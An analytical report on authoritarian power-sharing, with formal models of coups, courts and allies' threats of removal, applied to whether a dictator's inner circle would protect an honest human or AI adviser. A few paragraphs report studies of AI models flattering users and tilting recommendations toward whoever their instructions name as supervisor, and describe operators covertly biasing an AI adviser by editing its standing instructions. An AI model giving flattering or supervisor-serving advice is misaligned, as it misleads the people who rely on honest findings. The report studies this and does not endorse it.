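# Can an autocrat's inner circle keep his advisers honest? Power-sharing, collective leadership and AI advice

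## The problem: an honest adviser whom no court can protect

Authoritarian power-sharing is the arrangement by which the leader of an autocracy and the people he depends on divide offices, resources and decisions among themselves. Political scientists study it mostly to explain why some dictators fall early and others rule until they die. It also bears on whether such a leader can get advice he does not want to hear. Suppose an adviser tells a leader that his main policy, say a war, is failing. The leader can dismiss a human adviser, find someone more agreeable or have the police arrest him. If the adviser is an AI system, he can order its operators to reprogram or replace it. Democratic leaders get rid of advisers too, but those advisers can usually still publish, sue or testify. In an autocracy no court or legislature can overrule the leader, and the only people who might stop him are those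 whose support he needs to stay in power.

A similar case occurred recently in Russia. On August 16, 2026, the state development corporation VEB.RF dismissed Andrei Klepach, its chief economist for 12 years. In May he had told a discussion club of economists that Russia could not win a "war of attrition" with Ukraine and was falling behind its competitors. According to The Insider's *State corporation VEB fires chief economist Andrei Klepach*, which relays reporting by the independent outlet The Bell, he was dismissed after the media noticed the speech, and one source attributed the dismissal to "a call from above". His forecast was fairly mild. He expected growth of no more than 1.5% in 2027 and no imminent collapse. Russian officials responded that the economy was sound, the Swedish business site Realtid reported in *Ryssland sparkar toppekonom*. Unlike the imagined adviser, Klepach was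 speaking to fellow economists and not to Vladimir Putin, and the reported reason for his dismissal comes from two people whom The Bell did not name. But other economists in Russian state bodies could become more careful without being certain why he was dismissed.

### Why fear spoils advice

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the dictator's dilemma, and he originally applied it to the public. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship, Wintrobe (1998) observed that a dictator can command applause but cannot know whether people worship him or merely obey the command to worship. His example is the emperor Nero. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending Nero every prize for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Subjects who fear a ruler more tell him less, and the less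 he knows, the more reason he has to fear them.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a formal model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition can observe which. Both see only a public signal, which one can think of as applause. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets it with probability *q*, and *q* rises with the repressiveness of the regime, because frightened people clap. If *p* is the probability that everyone assigned to the ruler's popularity beforehand, then the probability that he is popular, given applause, is

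*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If the ruler's initial belief *p* is 0.4, for example, applause raises the probability to about 77% in a mild regime where *q* is 0.2, but only to about 45% in a harsh one where *q* is 0.8.

In the model, repression also makes security forces easier to mobilize, so the dilemma does not always arise. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the applause is genuine and leaves the ruler alone. In a very repressive one, the applause reveals nothing about his popularity, but the ruler can send out the security forces every time. At some levels of repression in between, a ruler who was rather unlikely to be popular in the first place gambles that the applause is genuine. Gehlbach and colleagues compare this to the gamble of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian leader who in December 1989 addressed a crowd that his own officials had assembled, was jeered, and was dead within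 four days. Wintrobe's dilemma therefore does not mean that every dictator is ignorant of his true support, or that each additional policeman makes him less safe.

Later writers stretched the term from the public to the leader's own officials. In *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), it means that a dictator "will never know the true state of affairs in his country" because the people around him distort what reaches him. This claim is broader than the one about Nero's audiences, but the formula above also applies if we treat applause as an adviser's report that a policy is working and *q* as the chance that he would write the same report if the policy were failing. (Gehlbach and colleagues do not apply it this way.) A frightened adviser's praise then barely moves a sensible leader's estimate, but his bad news would be entirely believable, since nobody in such a regime has a reason to invent it.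 A leader who punishes bad news therefore loses the only reports he could have trusted.

The evidence that this happens among officials is mostly indirect. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, argue that people who depend entirely on the leader withhold what he does not want to hear, out of fear of reprisal, and that leaders who handpick their circle should suffer from this most. They tested the idea by comparing how often different kinds of dictator misread foreign adversaries' signals. They report that the book's tests consistently link a regime's institutions to its political outcomes, though they concede a good deal of measurement error. A leader can also misjudge an adversary for reasons unrelated to his advisers. There are also well-known cases. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the field, group Ceauşescu with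 Hosni Mubarak, who seemed unaware of his unpopularity the day before he lost power in Egypt in 2011, and Putin, who apparently relied on poor intelligence when he ordered the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Egorov and Sonin argue that the leader stays poorly informed because every source of information has drawbacks. A free press would tell him what is going wrong, but it would also tell the citizens and let them learn how many others are discontented. Sources under his control are safer but less reliable. Able subordinates see more, but may also be quicker to betray him. Their earlier survey, *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), goes further and describes the advisory bodies and intelligence services of autocracies as often built to do the opposite of informing anyone.

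### No one outside to appeal to

A leader who understood all this might promise his advisers that they could speak freely, but nothing would hold him to it on the day a finding embarrassed him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik starts from the premises that dictatorships lack any independent authority with the power to enforce agreements among the main political actors, and that violence is always in the background as the final way to settle their conflicts. Boix and Svolik (2009) explained why the missing authority cannot simply be supplied. An authority able to guarantee the bargain between a dictator and his allies would itself be a check on the dictator's power. A statute protecting the national statistics office has the same problem. The leader can repeal it or ignore it, and if the chief statistician objects, the outcome depends on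 who commands the police.

That leaves the people inside the regime. Svolik calls them the ruling coalition, meaning those who support the dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. This report calls them the inner circle, and each member an ally. Allies matter because they remove leaders more often than anyone else does. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds, and popular uprisings removed only 32. The count leaves out leaders who died in office, lost a vote in a ruling body or handed power to an heir, so it shows who removes dictators when someone does, but little about how often allies try.

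Party organs such as a politburo (a small committee at the top of a ruling party) bring a leader's allies together regularly and under known rules, which makes it easier for them to see what he is doing and to act together. A professional military does the same and also has weapons. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect military rulers to be the easiest to unseat, followed by the heads of single-party regimes and then by personalist dictators, whose supporters are handpicked and compete for their favor. In one of their examples, Yakubu Gowon's colleagues overthrew him in Nigeria in 1975 partly because he no longer consulted the Supreme Military Council. The soldiers were enforcing their own right to be heard, though, and they could resent being left out without caring whether an adviser was heard.

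Allies can do this only while they have a credible threat to remove the leader, one they would carry out and that could succeed. Autocracies fall into two kinds depending on whether allies have such a threat. Under collective leadership, a group divides responsibilities and decides major questions together, and the leader has to reckon with it. Under personal rule, no body or group in the regime can remove or overrule him. Svolik draws a similar line between "contested" and "established" autocrats and finds it already in Machiavelli, who contrasted the King of France, unable to strip his barons of their privileges without danger to himself, with the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves. A single regime can change from one kind to the other. Stalin became a different sort of ruler after the purges, when he controlled the fate of every Soviet official.

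Formal rules alone do not keep a leadership collective. China had institutions of collective leadership under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping as well as under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, but Svolik judges that they constrained only Jiang and Hu, who presided over two evenly balanced coalitions. In a resolution on party history that Svolik quotes at the start of his chapter *When and Why Institutions Contribute to Authoritarian Stability* (2012), the Communist Party itself admitted that its laws on inner-party democracy in the Mao years "lacked due authority". Under personal rule, an adviser has nobody he can usefully turn to. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on how dictators come to make disastrous choices, even better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop the decision. Under collective leadership, an adviser has potential defenders, though they may not defend him.

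### What an adviser's independence consists of

An adviser is independent to the extent that he can report unwelcome findings without anyone altering them, cutting him off or punishing him. This depends on who appoints him, who supplies his data, who hears his findings and who can punish him. An AI adviser is an AI system that supplies analysis or recommendations to the leader or a ruling body. In such a system, the counterparts of these four factors are the model, the data, the recipients of its answers and its standing instructions, together called its settings.

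A leader who appoints his advisers seldom needs to threaten them, because he can choose people who already agree with him. Choosing an AI model is comparable, since models trained differently tend to say different things. Many developers train models on human preferences: people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to the late Qin court in ancient China, with the model learning to please its evaluators as courtiers learned to please the throne. No experiment supports this analogy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that points partly the other way, in which 1,500 participants received AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably flattering and disproportionately offered considerations in favor of what people already leaned towards, yet on average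 its advice moved them away from their first leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. This effect weakened when the experimenters made the AI more sycophantic. Unlike such a leader, the participants could not replace the model if they disliked its answers.

Whoever controls the data can corrupt an adviser's advice without tampering with the adviser. An honest agronomist given false harvest figures will recommend the wrong thing. Repression also makes the data less useful to AI. According to the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), citizens who fear repression change their behavior, so the data they leave behind contain less useful information and an AI system trained on those data performs worse. The paper is about AI as an instrument of control, but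 a system that advises on public opinion would learn from the same fearful citizens.

It also matters who receives an adviser's findings. If they go to the leader alone, he can suppress one without touching the adviser. If every member of a politburo gets the same report at the same time, he needs the others' cooperation to suppress it. For an AI adviser, the audience depends on who has an account, who can question the system and who can read the record of its answers. Klepach's case suggests that a large audience does not protect an adviser by itself. He had long defended forecasts gloomier than the official ones in public, and he kept his post at VEB until the press took up one speech. To help an adviser, the audience has to include people who can punish the leader for silencing him.

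Human and AI advisers differ most in how punishment affects them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even the severest methods of an authoritarian state cannot threaten an AI into compliance, and that AI will therefore make such states less secure. That argument concerns autonomous systems that act beyond their owners' control. An AI adviser running on the government's own machines is in a weaker position, because an operator can change its next answer without threatening it, by rewriting its standing instructions, the text it receives before every question.

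Small changes to an AI adviser's instructions may be enough to bias its advice. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave eight leading AI models information about the merits of an investment and varied only the two sentences of their standing instructions that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an external auditor. The recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's personal interests, more strongly when the supervisor was the chief executive than when it was the board or the auditor. Nobody had instructed the models to favor anyone. The study was set in a company, so extending the result to a head of state and a politburo is still a guess. If the result holds there, a leader could bias an AI adviser merely by telling it whom it worked for, and his allies would have no dismissal or arrest to notice.

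### Protection and capture

Allies who step in on an adviser's behalf may be protecting it or capturing it. Protection means that they punish whoever corrupts the adviser, even when its findings hurt the allies themselves. Capture means that one or more allies shape the findings to suit themselves. This differs from the "loyalty capture" in the experiment above, a bias that arises without anyone shaping the findings. Protection and capture can look alike from outside for years. For example, a defense minister who resents a costly industrial program will gladly defend an economist who reports that it is failing, but his support shows only that the finding was useful to him.

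An ally who protects an adviser, rather than controlling it, backs the adviser even when its findings hurt him. If the same economist next reports that the army is overstating its readiness, and the minister still resists the economist's removal, that is protection, whatever his motive. He may calculate that he will want an honest economist again next year. If he instead has the readiness figures withheld, or arranges for the economist's successor to come from his own ministry, the adviser now serves him instead of the ruler.

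The test gives no result until an unwelcome finding arrives, and an ally who has thoroughly captured an adviser will make sure none does. A long quiet period is therefore ambiguous and perhaps a bad sign. The test also has to cover findings that hurt every ally at once, such as a report on corruption throughout the ruling body, because allies who protect an adviser against one another may still agree to keep that report from being written.

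When an autocrat tries to silence an honest adviser, will his inner circle punish him, even if the adviser's findings also hurt its members? If the adviser is an AI system whose settings a few people can change, will those members defend the system's honesty or take control of it for themselves?

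## How allies check a leader: the threat of removal

An ally who objects to an adviser's dismissal can argue with the leader, but the leader need not listen unless he could lose office by refusing. Boix and Svolik (2013) built a formal model of the threat of removal in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*. In the model, the leader cannot govern alone, so he recruits allies by promising them a share of the benefits of governing, such as revenue, appointments or favorable policies. Nobody can enforce the promise, so if he breaks it, the allies can only rebel in favor of a challenger, whether through a coup, a plot or an open revolt.

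### How many allies must rebel

Total political power in the model is 1. The leader controls a share λ, and the rest belongs to notables, people with local influence who have little national power when they act alone. The leader stays in office only if he and his allies together hold at least a share κ. He recruits no more allies than he needs because he has to pay each one. If he needs κ0 at the outset, his allies contribute κ0 − λ.

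The share he needs can change later. In a quiet year he may survive with less than κ0, and after a military defeat he may need more than he did the year before. Let κt be the share he needs at time t, so that a low κt means a strong regime. If a fraction ρ of the allies desert him, he keeps λ + (1 − ρ)(κ0 − λ), and he falls if that is less than κt. The fraction he can just survive is

ρ* = (κ0 − κt) / (κ0 − λ)

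The numerator is the power he can afford to lose, and the denominator is the power his allies hold.

Suppose the leader needed 0.6 when he formed his coalition, needs 0.5 now (κt) and controls 0.4 himself. His allies hold 0.2 and he can spare 0.1 of it, so ρ* is 0.1/0.2, and more than half the allies must rebel to bring him down. With ten equal allies, he survives five desertions and falls at the sixth. If a crisis raises κt to 0.55, he can spare only 0.05, and anything over a quarter of the allies is enough.

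### When one ally would join

Each ally has to decide whether to rebel without knowing what the others will do. If they all knew exactly what a rebellion would bring them, the model would resemble a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if enough of them take part. Over a wide range of circumstances, each ally would do best to stay loyal if the others stayed loyal and to rebel if enough of them rebelled. The model would give no way to tell which would happen.

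Boix and Svolik get around this by giving each ally a slightly different private impression of the situation. In the 2013 version, the allies are unsure how strong the regime is. In Boix and Svolik's 2009 version, they are unsure how much the challenger would give them, because in a dictatorship any talk about replacing the leader has to go through secret channels. The 2009 version makes the ally's calculation easy to follow. An ally who stays loyal gets his promised share *b* if the leader survives and nothing if the leader falls. An ally who joins the challenger gets what the challenger offers, which he estimates at *s*, but if the rebellion fails he also suffers a punishment *r*. (He keeps the offer even then, since a defeated challenger may still look after his followers in opposition or exile.)

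Consider an ally who is exactly undecided. He cannot tell whether most of the others have a better or a worse impression of the challenger than he has, so every possible turnout seems equally likely to him. For him, the probability that too few allies rebel is therefore simply ρ*. Loyalty is worth ρ*·*b* and rebellion is worth *s* − ρ*·*r*. Setting the two equal gives the cutoff

*s** = ρ* (*b* + *r*)

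and he rebels if the offer looks better than *s**.

With ρ* at one half, a promised share of 1 and a punishment of 2, the cutoff is 1.5, so the challenger has to offer 50% more than the ally gets now. If the punishment rises to 4, the cutoff rises to 2.5. If instead a crisis lowers ρ* to a quarter, with the punishment still at 2, the cutoff falls to 0.75. The ally would then join the challenger for less than his present share, because he gets nothing for staying loyal to a leader who falls. The same comparison works if the offer is known but the regime's strength is uncertain. An ally then rebels once the regime looks weak enough to him.

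Boix and Svolik deliberately make the cutoff depend on how power is divided, what the leader pays and how he punishes. Other theorists, including Roger Myerson in his account of the leader's court, stress that institutions help allies form shared expectations about when to punish a leader. Boix and Svolik accept that this could happen in principle but doubt that it decides rebellions, given how much the participants stand to lose. The disagreement matters for an adviser because, if shared expectations can decide a rebellion, a well-known rule against silencing advisers might help even fairly weak allies, whereas in the Boix-Svolik model it would help them very little.

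### What regular meetings add

The 2009 version also explains why allies want formal bodies when no outsider will enforce the rules. Governing yields a good return in some years and nothing in others. Only the leader knows for sure which kind of year it was, so he can keep a good year's return and blame a crisis. If four years in five are good and the allies rebel whenever their payment fails to arrive, even an honest leader has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting through ten years without a rebellion. If they never rebel over a missing payment, he can claim a crisis every year.

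A politburo, ruling council or legislature that meets regularly under known rules reduces this problem. The allies learn more about how the government is doing, and they notice if the leader cancels meetings or ignores the rules. They then have less reason to suspect an honest leader and a better chance of catching a dishonest one, so the coalition can survive circumstances that would otherwise break it up. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, likewise argues that sharing power in a way his allies can rely on makes a leader less vulnerable to conspiracies, coups and violent rebellions.

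This works only while the allies' threat of rebellion is credible. Minutes and accounts can show allies that the leader has cheated, but that is no help if they cannot remove him. The model therefore implies that leaders will abandon such bodies, or strip them of any real function, once the balance of power has moved far enough in their favor.

Boix and Svolik tested this theory with data that follow dictatorships over time. They asked whether legislatures disappear when power shifts towards the leader. They could not observe the balance of power directly, so they used two stand-ins, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. Presumably, a leader who relies on one export commodity needs his allies less, and one who has lost a superpower patron needs them more. Both measures affected whether legislatures existed, in the direction the theory predicts. Leaders in dictatorships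 with such institutions also stayed in power longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. Boix and Svolik's case studies are the Soviet Politburo, which they read as evidence that the balance of power decides whether such a body works, and Mexico in the years before its long period of single-party rule.

The stand-ins are rough because much else changed when the Cold War ended. Magaloni notes that regimes holding multiparty elections under a dominant party afterward displaced single-party and military dictatorships as the most common form of autocracy. A leader who founded a legislature in 1992 may have been responding to foreign donors, however strong or weak his allies were.

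A deeper problem with the result about tenure is that the stability attributed to institutions may come from the balance of power behind them. On Boix and Svolik's own theory, institutions survive where allies are already strong. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) describe a recognized difficulty for the whole field, which is that institutions may result from the politics they seem to explain. This suggests judging whether a politburo can be trusted to defend an adviser by the resources its members control rather than by its rules.

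### From contested to established rule

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models a leader whose position gives him opportunities to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies may try to deter him by threatening a coup. His rule stays contested while that threat works, and he becomes an established autocrat once he has gained too much power for it to work.

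The table uses Boix and Svolik's formula to illustrate how quickly the threat of removal can fade. It keeps the numbers used above (κ0 = 0.6, κt = 0.5, a promised share of 1 and a punishment of 2) and changes only the leader's own share of power.

| Leader's own share (λ) | Power his allies hold | Share of allies who must rebel (ρ*) | Offer that would tempt an ally (*s**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | one third | 1.0 |
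| 0.40 | 0.20 | one half | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | two thirds | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | all | 3.0 |

In this example, a leader who controls half of all power can survive the desertion of every ally. At that point, a challenger's offer would have to be so good that an ally would accept it even if he knew the rebellion would fail. Increases in the leader's share of power also matter more as it approaches half. An increase from 0.30 to 0.40 raises the required share of rebels by 17 percentage points, while an increase from 0.45 to 0.50 raises it by 33.

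The allies do not stop him at 0.35 because they still receive their promised share at each step, and rebelling over a small encroachment carries the same punishment as rebelling over a large one. Each step they let pass makes the next one harder to resist. The purges under Xi Jinping may have worked this way, and AI could raise λ without any purge if it took over work that a leader now needs allies to do. Taking sole control of the body that reports to everyone on the economy could also be such a step, although neither model treats information as a form of power in its own right.

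### Offices that make the threat real

Most autocracies have a ruling party or a legislature, but many of these institutions do not restrain the leader. Boix and Svolik find that 80 to 90% of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990 had at least one party. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, reports that almost half of the ruling parties in the dominant-party regimes of 1946–2008 did not outlive the founding leader's death or departure, though one would expect parties to matter most in these regimes. Her example of an empty institution is the party of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) from 1965 to 1997. He declared a one-party state and glorified the party, but purged its elites whenever he liked.

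Meng argues that institutions bind a leader only when they give his rivals access to the state. A vice president or defense minister can use the office's staff, money and contacts to build his own following. He also becomes the obvious person for other discontented allies to gather around, particularly if the constitution names him as successor. The appointment moves power away from the leader even if the leader picked him personally.

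In her model, leaders do this when they are weak. A leader and an ally divide the benefits of office over two periods. The ally's chance of deposing the leader varies between periods, and both can see it. Fighting destroys part of the benefits. Suppose each period's benefits are worth 1, fighting destroys a tenth of them, and the ally's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95%. If the leader takes office when that chance is 85%, rebelling is worth 1.53 to the ally (two periods of benefits, less a tenth, times 0.85). The leader can hand over all of the first period's benefits, but he cannot commit himself to being generous in the second, when the ally may be weak. The ally can expect only about 0.43 from the second period, or 1.43 in total, so he rebels.

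The leader can prevent this by giving the ally an office that guarantees him a minimum chance of deposing the leader later. Here a minimum of about 23% is enough, because it raises what the ally expects in the second period to 0.53 and closes the gap. The leader also does better, expecting about 0.47 compared with 0.27 if he fights. If the ally's chance at the start had been below about 79%, the leader would not have needed to share power. Leaders who take over in a strong position can therefore remain unconstrained for their whole time in office, which fits Meng's observation that early decisions about institutions shape the rest of a leader's rule.

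*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) uses the same idea to define power-sharing in general. An arrangement qualifies only if it gives the other side a share of the spoils and also shifts enough power that taking the share back would harm the leader. If it only hands out benefits, it is a "pure spoils transfer". Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich monarchies give citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give citizens no means to resist if the state withdraws them. By the same definition, a minister has a benefit but no share of power if he can read the leader's AI adviser only through an account that the leader's office can close.

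These arrangements can rest on institutions, such as control over what a legislature debates, or on force, such as command of troops. Meng and colleagues point out that institutional arrangements are hardest to make credible where institutions are weak, which is where the other side needs them most. Force can take their place, but a minister with troops to protect his position can also use them to overthrow the leader.

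Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, examined this danger. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice presidency and defense ministry among the three main warring parties and provided for a merged army. Before the armies merged, the defense minister turned his own troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. Paine cites research on Africa that found that members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups, and succeed at them, more often than members of excluded groups. African leaders often keep the defense ministry for themselves or give it to members of their own party.

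Paine's model shows when a leader would rather fight than share. Let *p* be his rival's present chance of overthrowing him, *p′* the higher chance after power-sharing, and *c* the fraction of the state's wealth that fighting destroys. If the leader shares and keeps the peace, he ends up with 1 − *p′*(1 − *c*). If he refuses and fights straight away, he expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). It follows that he shares only if

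*p′* − *p* ≤ *c* / (1 − *c*)

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the wealth, the leader accepts an increase of up to 25 percentage points in his rival's chances of winning. If it would destroy a tenth, he accepts only about 11. Beyond these limits, he prefers to risk a revolt now, while his position is stronger. A believable promise never to use the new strength would prevent this, but the rival has no way to make one. In other models, the leader is usually the only one whose promises can't be trusted.

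Sharing power sometimes helps keep the peace too. In an extension of the model, the leader occasionally gets a chance to cancel the deal, and he gets fewer chances when his rival is stronger. Sharing power can therefore persuade a rival to accept a deal he would otherwise distrust. Whether it does depends on how much of the rival's new strength is useful for defense and how much for attack, and on whether the leader will still agree to the deal.

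The rivals in Paine's paper include rebel armies and regional lords as well as ministers, so not everything in it applies to an inner circle. His argument still makes it doubtful that a leader would accept a body strong enough to protect his adviser. If the leader cannot stop an ally from seeing honest reports of the regime's failures, the ally can use them to plot against him. A leader who knows this may object to sharing the adviser's reports even if he doesn't mind hearing the truth himself.

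### Do these checks change decisions?

The best-known statistical evidence that allies' power to punish a leader affects what he does comes from research on war. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argued that insiders in some dictatorships hold leaders to account for their foreign policy. She developed new measures that separate regimes where insiders can do this from personalist regimes where they cannot, and regimes whose insiders are civilians from those whose insiders are military officers. She then compared how often each kind of autocracy started conflicts.

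Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks expected juntas to use more force because the insiders who can punish the leader are officers, who are less skeptical about using it. In personalist regimes, no predictable mechanism restrains or removes an overly belligerent leader. Similarly, Peceny and Butler (2004) reported in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* that, in earlier work using Barbara Geddes's data on types of autocracy, single-party regimes tended to be somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict.

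Weeks gives a second explanation for the violence of personalist regimes. The people who rise to lead them tend to have traits that make them more likely to use force. If that accounts for most of the difference, giving such a leader a strong politburo would change less than the comparison suggests.

Later statistical work found that military regimes are more likely to arise in countries facing threats to their territory, and that the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappears after controlling for those threats. When the same work also controlled for unmeasured differences between pairs of countries, civilian dictatorships appeared more prone to conflict than military ones. This directly challenges Weeks's contrast between civilians and officers, but does little to weaken her contrast between leaders who answer to insiders and leaders who answer to nobody.

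Even if Weeks is right, her study does not show that allies protect honest advice. Insiders may restrain a leader because he fears them or because they bring him better information, and counts of conflicts cannot separate the two explanations. Her argument about officers is more relevant to advisers. Strong allies hold a leader accountable for what they care about. If officers in a junta object to war less than civilians do, there is no reason to assume that strong allies in general will object to a falsified report.

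### When tampering with an adviser would trigger the threat

A leader might order his chief economist to rewrite a forecast, or have an operator change the standing instructions of an AI adviser. On Boix and Svolik's account, his allies can deter him only if they notice, enough of them would act, and the tampering matters more to them than the risk of a failed rebellion.

Meetings and records help allies notice interference with advice. If every member of a ruling council expects the economist's report on the first of the month, they will all see when it fails to arrive. They may not see that somebody has softened it, and if somebody edits an AI system's instructions, no report goes missing. The rules in Boix and Svolik's model work because allies can observe a violation, which is a strong assumption for this kind of tampering.

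The threat of removal also depends on enough allies being willing to act. In the example with ten equal allies, six must act. Suppressing one finding rarely hurts six people equally. A forecast of a war's cost may matter to the finance minister but embarrass the defense minister, who would be glad to see it suppressed.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the allies' only sanction in the model, rebellion, is so drastic. An ally rebels if the challenger's offer exceeds a cutoff of ρ*(*b* + *r*), and tampering with an adviser affects the cutoff only by lowering *b*, the value of staying loyal. With half the allies needed, a promised share of 1 and a punishment of 2, the cutoff was 1.5. Suppose losing honest advice reduces what an ally gets from the regime by a tenth, which is probably an overestimate. The cutoff falls to 1.45. If the leader had instead stopped paying him altogether,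 it would have fallen to 1.0.

The tampering also raises the leader's risk only slightly. If the challenger's offer is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 3, a range wide enough for the model to work with these payoffs, the chance of a successful rebellion is 37.5% before the tampering, 38.75% after it and 50% if the leader cheats openly by no longer paying. The numbers are invented, so the levels mean nothing, but the tampering adds only a tenth as much risk as open cheating. An increase of 1.25 percentage points might still deter a cautious leader from suppressing a trivial finding. It will hardly deter him from suppressing a finding that his war is failing, because publication could harm him far more than that.

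Rebellion is also very dangerous for the rebels. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik's summary of Svolik's data, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military and about a third involved overt violence. Someone who joins a conspiracy over a falsified forecast risks prison or death, so an ally who has a family and runs a ministry has strong reason to ignore the falsification.

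A leader who tampers with his adviser also makes his allies less likely to punish him for it. In the 2013 version of the model, allies decide whether to rebel based on how strong the regime looks. An honest report that the war is going badly makes it look weak, so suppressing the report makes a rebellion less likely, whatever the reason for it. The allies' threat is strongest in a crisis, when κt is high and fewer of them are needed, but a leader who controls the adviser can keep them from learning that there is a crisis.

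An ally's loss could be much larger than a tenth for two reasons. He may believe that the war will bring down the regime and him with it, which would make honest advice worth almost as much to him as his position. Or he may see the tampering as a sign of what the leader will do next, as when a leader takes control of the statistics office one year and the security service the next. Then the ally is defending his own share of power, and the adviser benefits as a side effect.

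Allies in a real regime can also resist the leader without rebelling. They can delay an appointment, vote against him in a committee or decline to carry out an order, and these would be more proportionate responses to a falsified forecast. Boix and Svolik leave out such steps, which probably work only while the leader believes that something worse could follow. Otherwise he can replace whoever opposed him, and an established autocrat could do so within hours.

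## Why the inner circle might protect an honest adviser

Few allies would risk a rebellion over one doctored forecast. They may still have a selfish reason to keep forecasts honest, because they need them to check on the leader. The argument goes like this:

1. An ally cannot see for himself whether the leader is keeping his bargains.
2. If an honest adviser reports on the regime's affairs and every ally hears the report, the allies can see it.
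3. So each ally gains from keeping the reports honest.

There are good reasons to accept the first premise. As in Boix and Svolik's 2009 model, an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the year was bad or the leader stole his share. He also may not know how the leader treats the other allies. The second premise holds if the adviser has access to the true figures and the leader cannot alter them before they reach the allies.

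The two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose that four years in five are good, that an ally should receive 1 in each good year, and that the leader falsely claims a crisis in half of the good years and withholds the payment. The ally loses 0.4 a year on average, so honest accounts are worth at most 0.4 a year to him. But an honest adviser may also report that the ally's own ministry is failing. If the ally would then lose a post worth 8 (ten years at 0.8), a 5% chance of such a report each year cancels the gain. The numbers are invented, but most ministers in an autocracy probably have something to hide. Allies could avoid this risk by agreeing that the adviser should not report failures in any of their ministries.

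Speaking up is also dangerous for the ally who does it, while every ally benefits from honest accounts, so each would rather leave the protest to someone else. The argument covers only findings that help allies check the leader, such as those on revenue, promotions and the distribution of contracts. An ally can learn little about whether he is getting his share from a report on crop science or the progress of a war. Allies might still defend such a report if the same adviser keeps the accounts, since a leader who can falsify the report can presumably falsify the accounts too.

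### Myerson's court

The best formal support for the argument comes from *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008). Myerson asked why anyone would fight for a leader who can break his promises once he has won. In his model, a ruler collects a steady revenue from an island, and challengers arrive at random. To stay in power, he must defeat each of them in battle with the help of supporters, whom Myerson calls captains. Each captain bears a cost in every battle and is rewarded afterward if his side wins.

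Take a revenue of 100 a year and a discount rate of 0.1, meaning that everyone values a payment next year about 10% less than one today. Challengers arrive at a rate *a* of 0.4, or one every two and a half years on average, and a battle costs each captain 1. If the ruler has *n* captains and his rival *m*, the ruler wins with probability

*p* = *n*^1.5 / (*n*^1.5 + *m*^1.5)

which is one half when the forces are equal. (The exponent 1.5 means that doubling an army more than doubles its odds.)

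A captain fights only if the reward makes up for the cost. The lowest yearly pay that does so is (0.1 + *a*)/*p*, which is 1 when the forces are equal. At that pay, a place beside a ruler who has just won is worth 2 to the captain, counting future battles. He has an even chance of getting it, so it just covers the 1 that the battle costs him. The ruler keeps 100 − *n* a year for as long as he survives. Allowing for discounting and for the risk of defeat, his reign is worth

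*V* = (100 − *n*) / (0.1 + *a* − *ap*) = (100 − *n*) / 0.3

How many captains he can keep depends on what happens when he cheats one of them. Suppose first that he deals with each captain separately, so a captain he cheats leaves, but the others never hear of it and keep serving for the same pay. Myerson calls such a ruler absolute. Cheating one captain saves him 1 a year and lowers his chance of winning the next battle by about 0.375/*n*. Since battles come 0.4 times a year and he stands to lose *V* in each, he loses an expected 0.15*V*/*n* a year. He keeps all his captains only while this loss is at least 1, which requires *n* ≤ 33.3. If he promised to pay 40 captains, cheating ten of them would lower his chance of winning from 50% to 39% but raise the value of his reign from 200 to about 204. Captains who can work this out will not believe his promise.

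Now suppose the captains meet regularly, so that all of them learn when the ruler cheats one. In what Myerson calls a weak court, they respond by refusing to fight the next time a challenger arrives. A ruler who cheats one captain might therefore as well cheat them all. He then keeps the full 100 a year until the next challenger arrives, an income worth 100/0.5, or 200. Honesty is worth (100 − *n*)/0.3, which is at least 200 if *n* is 40 or less. In a strong court the captains depose him at once, so cheating leaves him with nothing.

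| How the ruler deals with captains | What follows if he cheats one | Captains he can keep, with equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | That captain leaves | About 33 |
| Weak court | All refuse to fight the next challenger | 40 |
| Strong court | They depose him at once | Up to 100 |

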